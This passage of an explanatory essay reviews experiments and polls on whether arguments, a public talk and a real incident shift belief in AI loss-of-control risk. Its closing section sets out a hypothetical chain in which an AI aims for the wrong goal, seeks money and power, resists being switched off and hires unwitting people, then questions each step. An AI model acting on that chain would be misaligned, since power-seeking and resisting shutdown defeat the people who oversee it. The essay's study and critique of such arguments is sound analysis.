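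In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments underneath. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it, often after calling the argument fairly compelling. The arguments that did best in the main round were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. Arguments about dangerous new agents, which are closest to the chain, did less well.

Longer texts have a larger effect, but not necessarily on belief in a loss of control. Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, the readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and trusted safety testing less. The results on losing control were inconclusive. To avoid repetition, the researchers had asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

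A live event seems to have done more to change minds. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI threatens extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

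| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Most people didn't change their answer, and the average estimate of the risk rose by just 6 points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median could only jump from one range to the next.

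The pattern in the table could mean that inferential distance was the obstacle and an hour was long enough to reduce it, or that newcomers were easier to sway. The experts may also have given more weight to Kestin's counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might be better at understanding human values. This is speculation, since there were only ten experts, two of whom changed their answer.

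The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and its median estimate before the talk was already ten times that of AI researchers. The survey question also included the assumption that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. No comparison group heard a different talk, and the speaker was one of the paper's two authors. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, and in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect eventually wore off.

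Real incidents may persuade people who distrust both experts and arguments. After the July round, Engagious replaced the warnings by technology executives with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible. A true story avoids the problem that Tversky and Kahneman identified, because its details have already happened and can't make it less likely. But inferring a takeover from that attack still requires as many further assumptions as before. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds and gave no sample sizes, so its result still needs to be tested in a proper experiment.

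None of these studies asked people about each step separately before and after, so they can't show whether someone who became more worried had accepted step 4 or had only formed a worse impression of AI.

### Did the summer of 2026 change opinion?

Coxon's warning probably raised public concern about AI, though nobody can say by how much. Concern was higher in September than in earlier polls, and some observers saw a sudden jump. Franzen cites a chart from the polling firm Blue Rose Research in which 64% thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. The Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal described it as "a year's worth of changing attitudes about AI in one week". The firm is aligned with the Democrats, and a technology think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI. The chart is dated 9 September, one day after Coxon resigned, so his warning would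 have had very little time to cause the change.

Public opinion of AI was worsening before anyone resigned. Semafor reports that a Bentley University and Gallup poll found nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup reports that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73%.

Coxon's resignation reached more people than earlier ones had. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post, which had more than 100 million views within days, with a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that public opinion had changed since Leike's post. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March 2026, largely because people feared higher electricity bills, and this gave them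 a reason to listen to bad news about AI.

His other explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of people who came to believe Coxon is poor evidence about whether he was right.

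Polls taken before and after an event can't separate these causes, because everyone lived through all of them at once. Suppose concern had been rising by two points a month since the spring because of jobs and electricity bills. If it rose by ten points between June and September, the existing trend would account for six of them. To estimate the trend, pollsters would have to ask the same question every month, and few do. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. YouGov has the best data on concern about extinction, but it compares 2023 with September 2026 and can't show when in between concern rose.

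Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment. They could find people who hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack, tell a random half of them about it, and tell the others about an ordinary software failure. Any later difference in belief between the two groups would be due to which story they heard.

### The argument in plain words

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gets a similar argument into four sentences by going straight from capable agents with bad goals to a future that AI controls. That leaves out the steps people most often ask about. A version that keeps all seven might go like this:

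> Companies are building AI that may soon do most work better than people. They give it whole jobs to finish, not just questions to answer. Nobody can yet set exactly what such a system aims for, so some systems will aim for the wrong thing. Money and influence will help a system reach whatever goal it has, and being switched off won't, so it may try to gain power and stay on. It doesn't need robots, because it can hire people, and most of them will see only an ordinary job. By the time anyone tries to stop it, too much may depend on it. If it wins once, it can make sure nobody gets another chance to stop it.

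A careful listener should ask how wrong "the wrong thing" is, because a slight mismatch would only be a nuisance. They should also ask why, if the AI "may try to get more power", the attempt would be worth the risk.

The sentence about stopping it raises the practical question of who could switch the system off today and what they would lose by doing so. Someone could find this out for any particular company. The last sentence makes the strongest claim and has the least evidence. People can still stop work as long as the machines need them to run the power stations.
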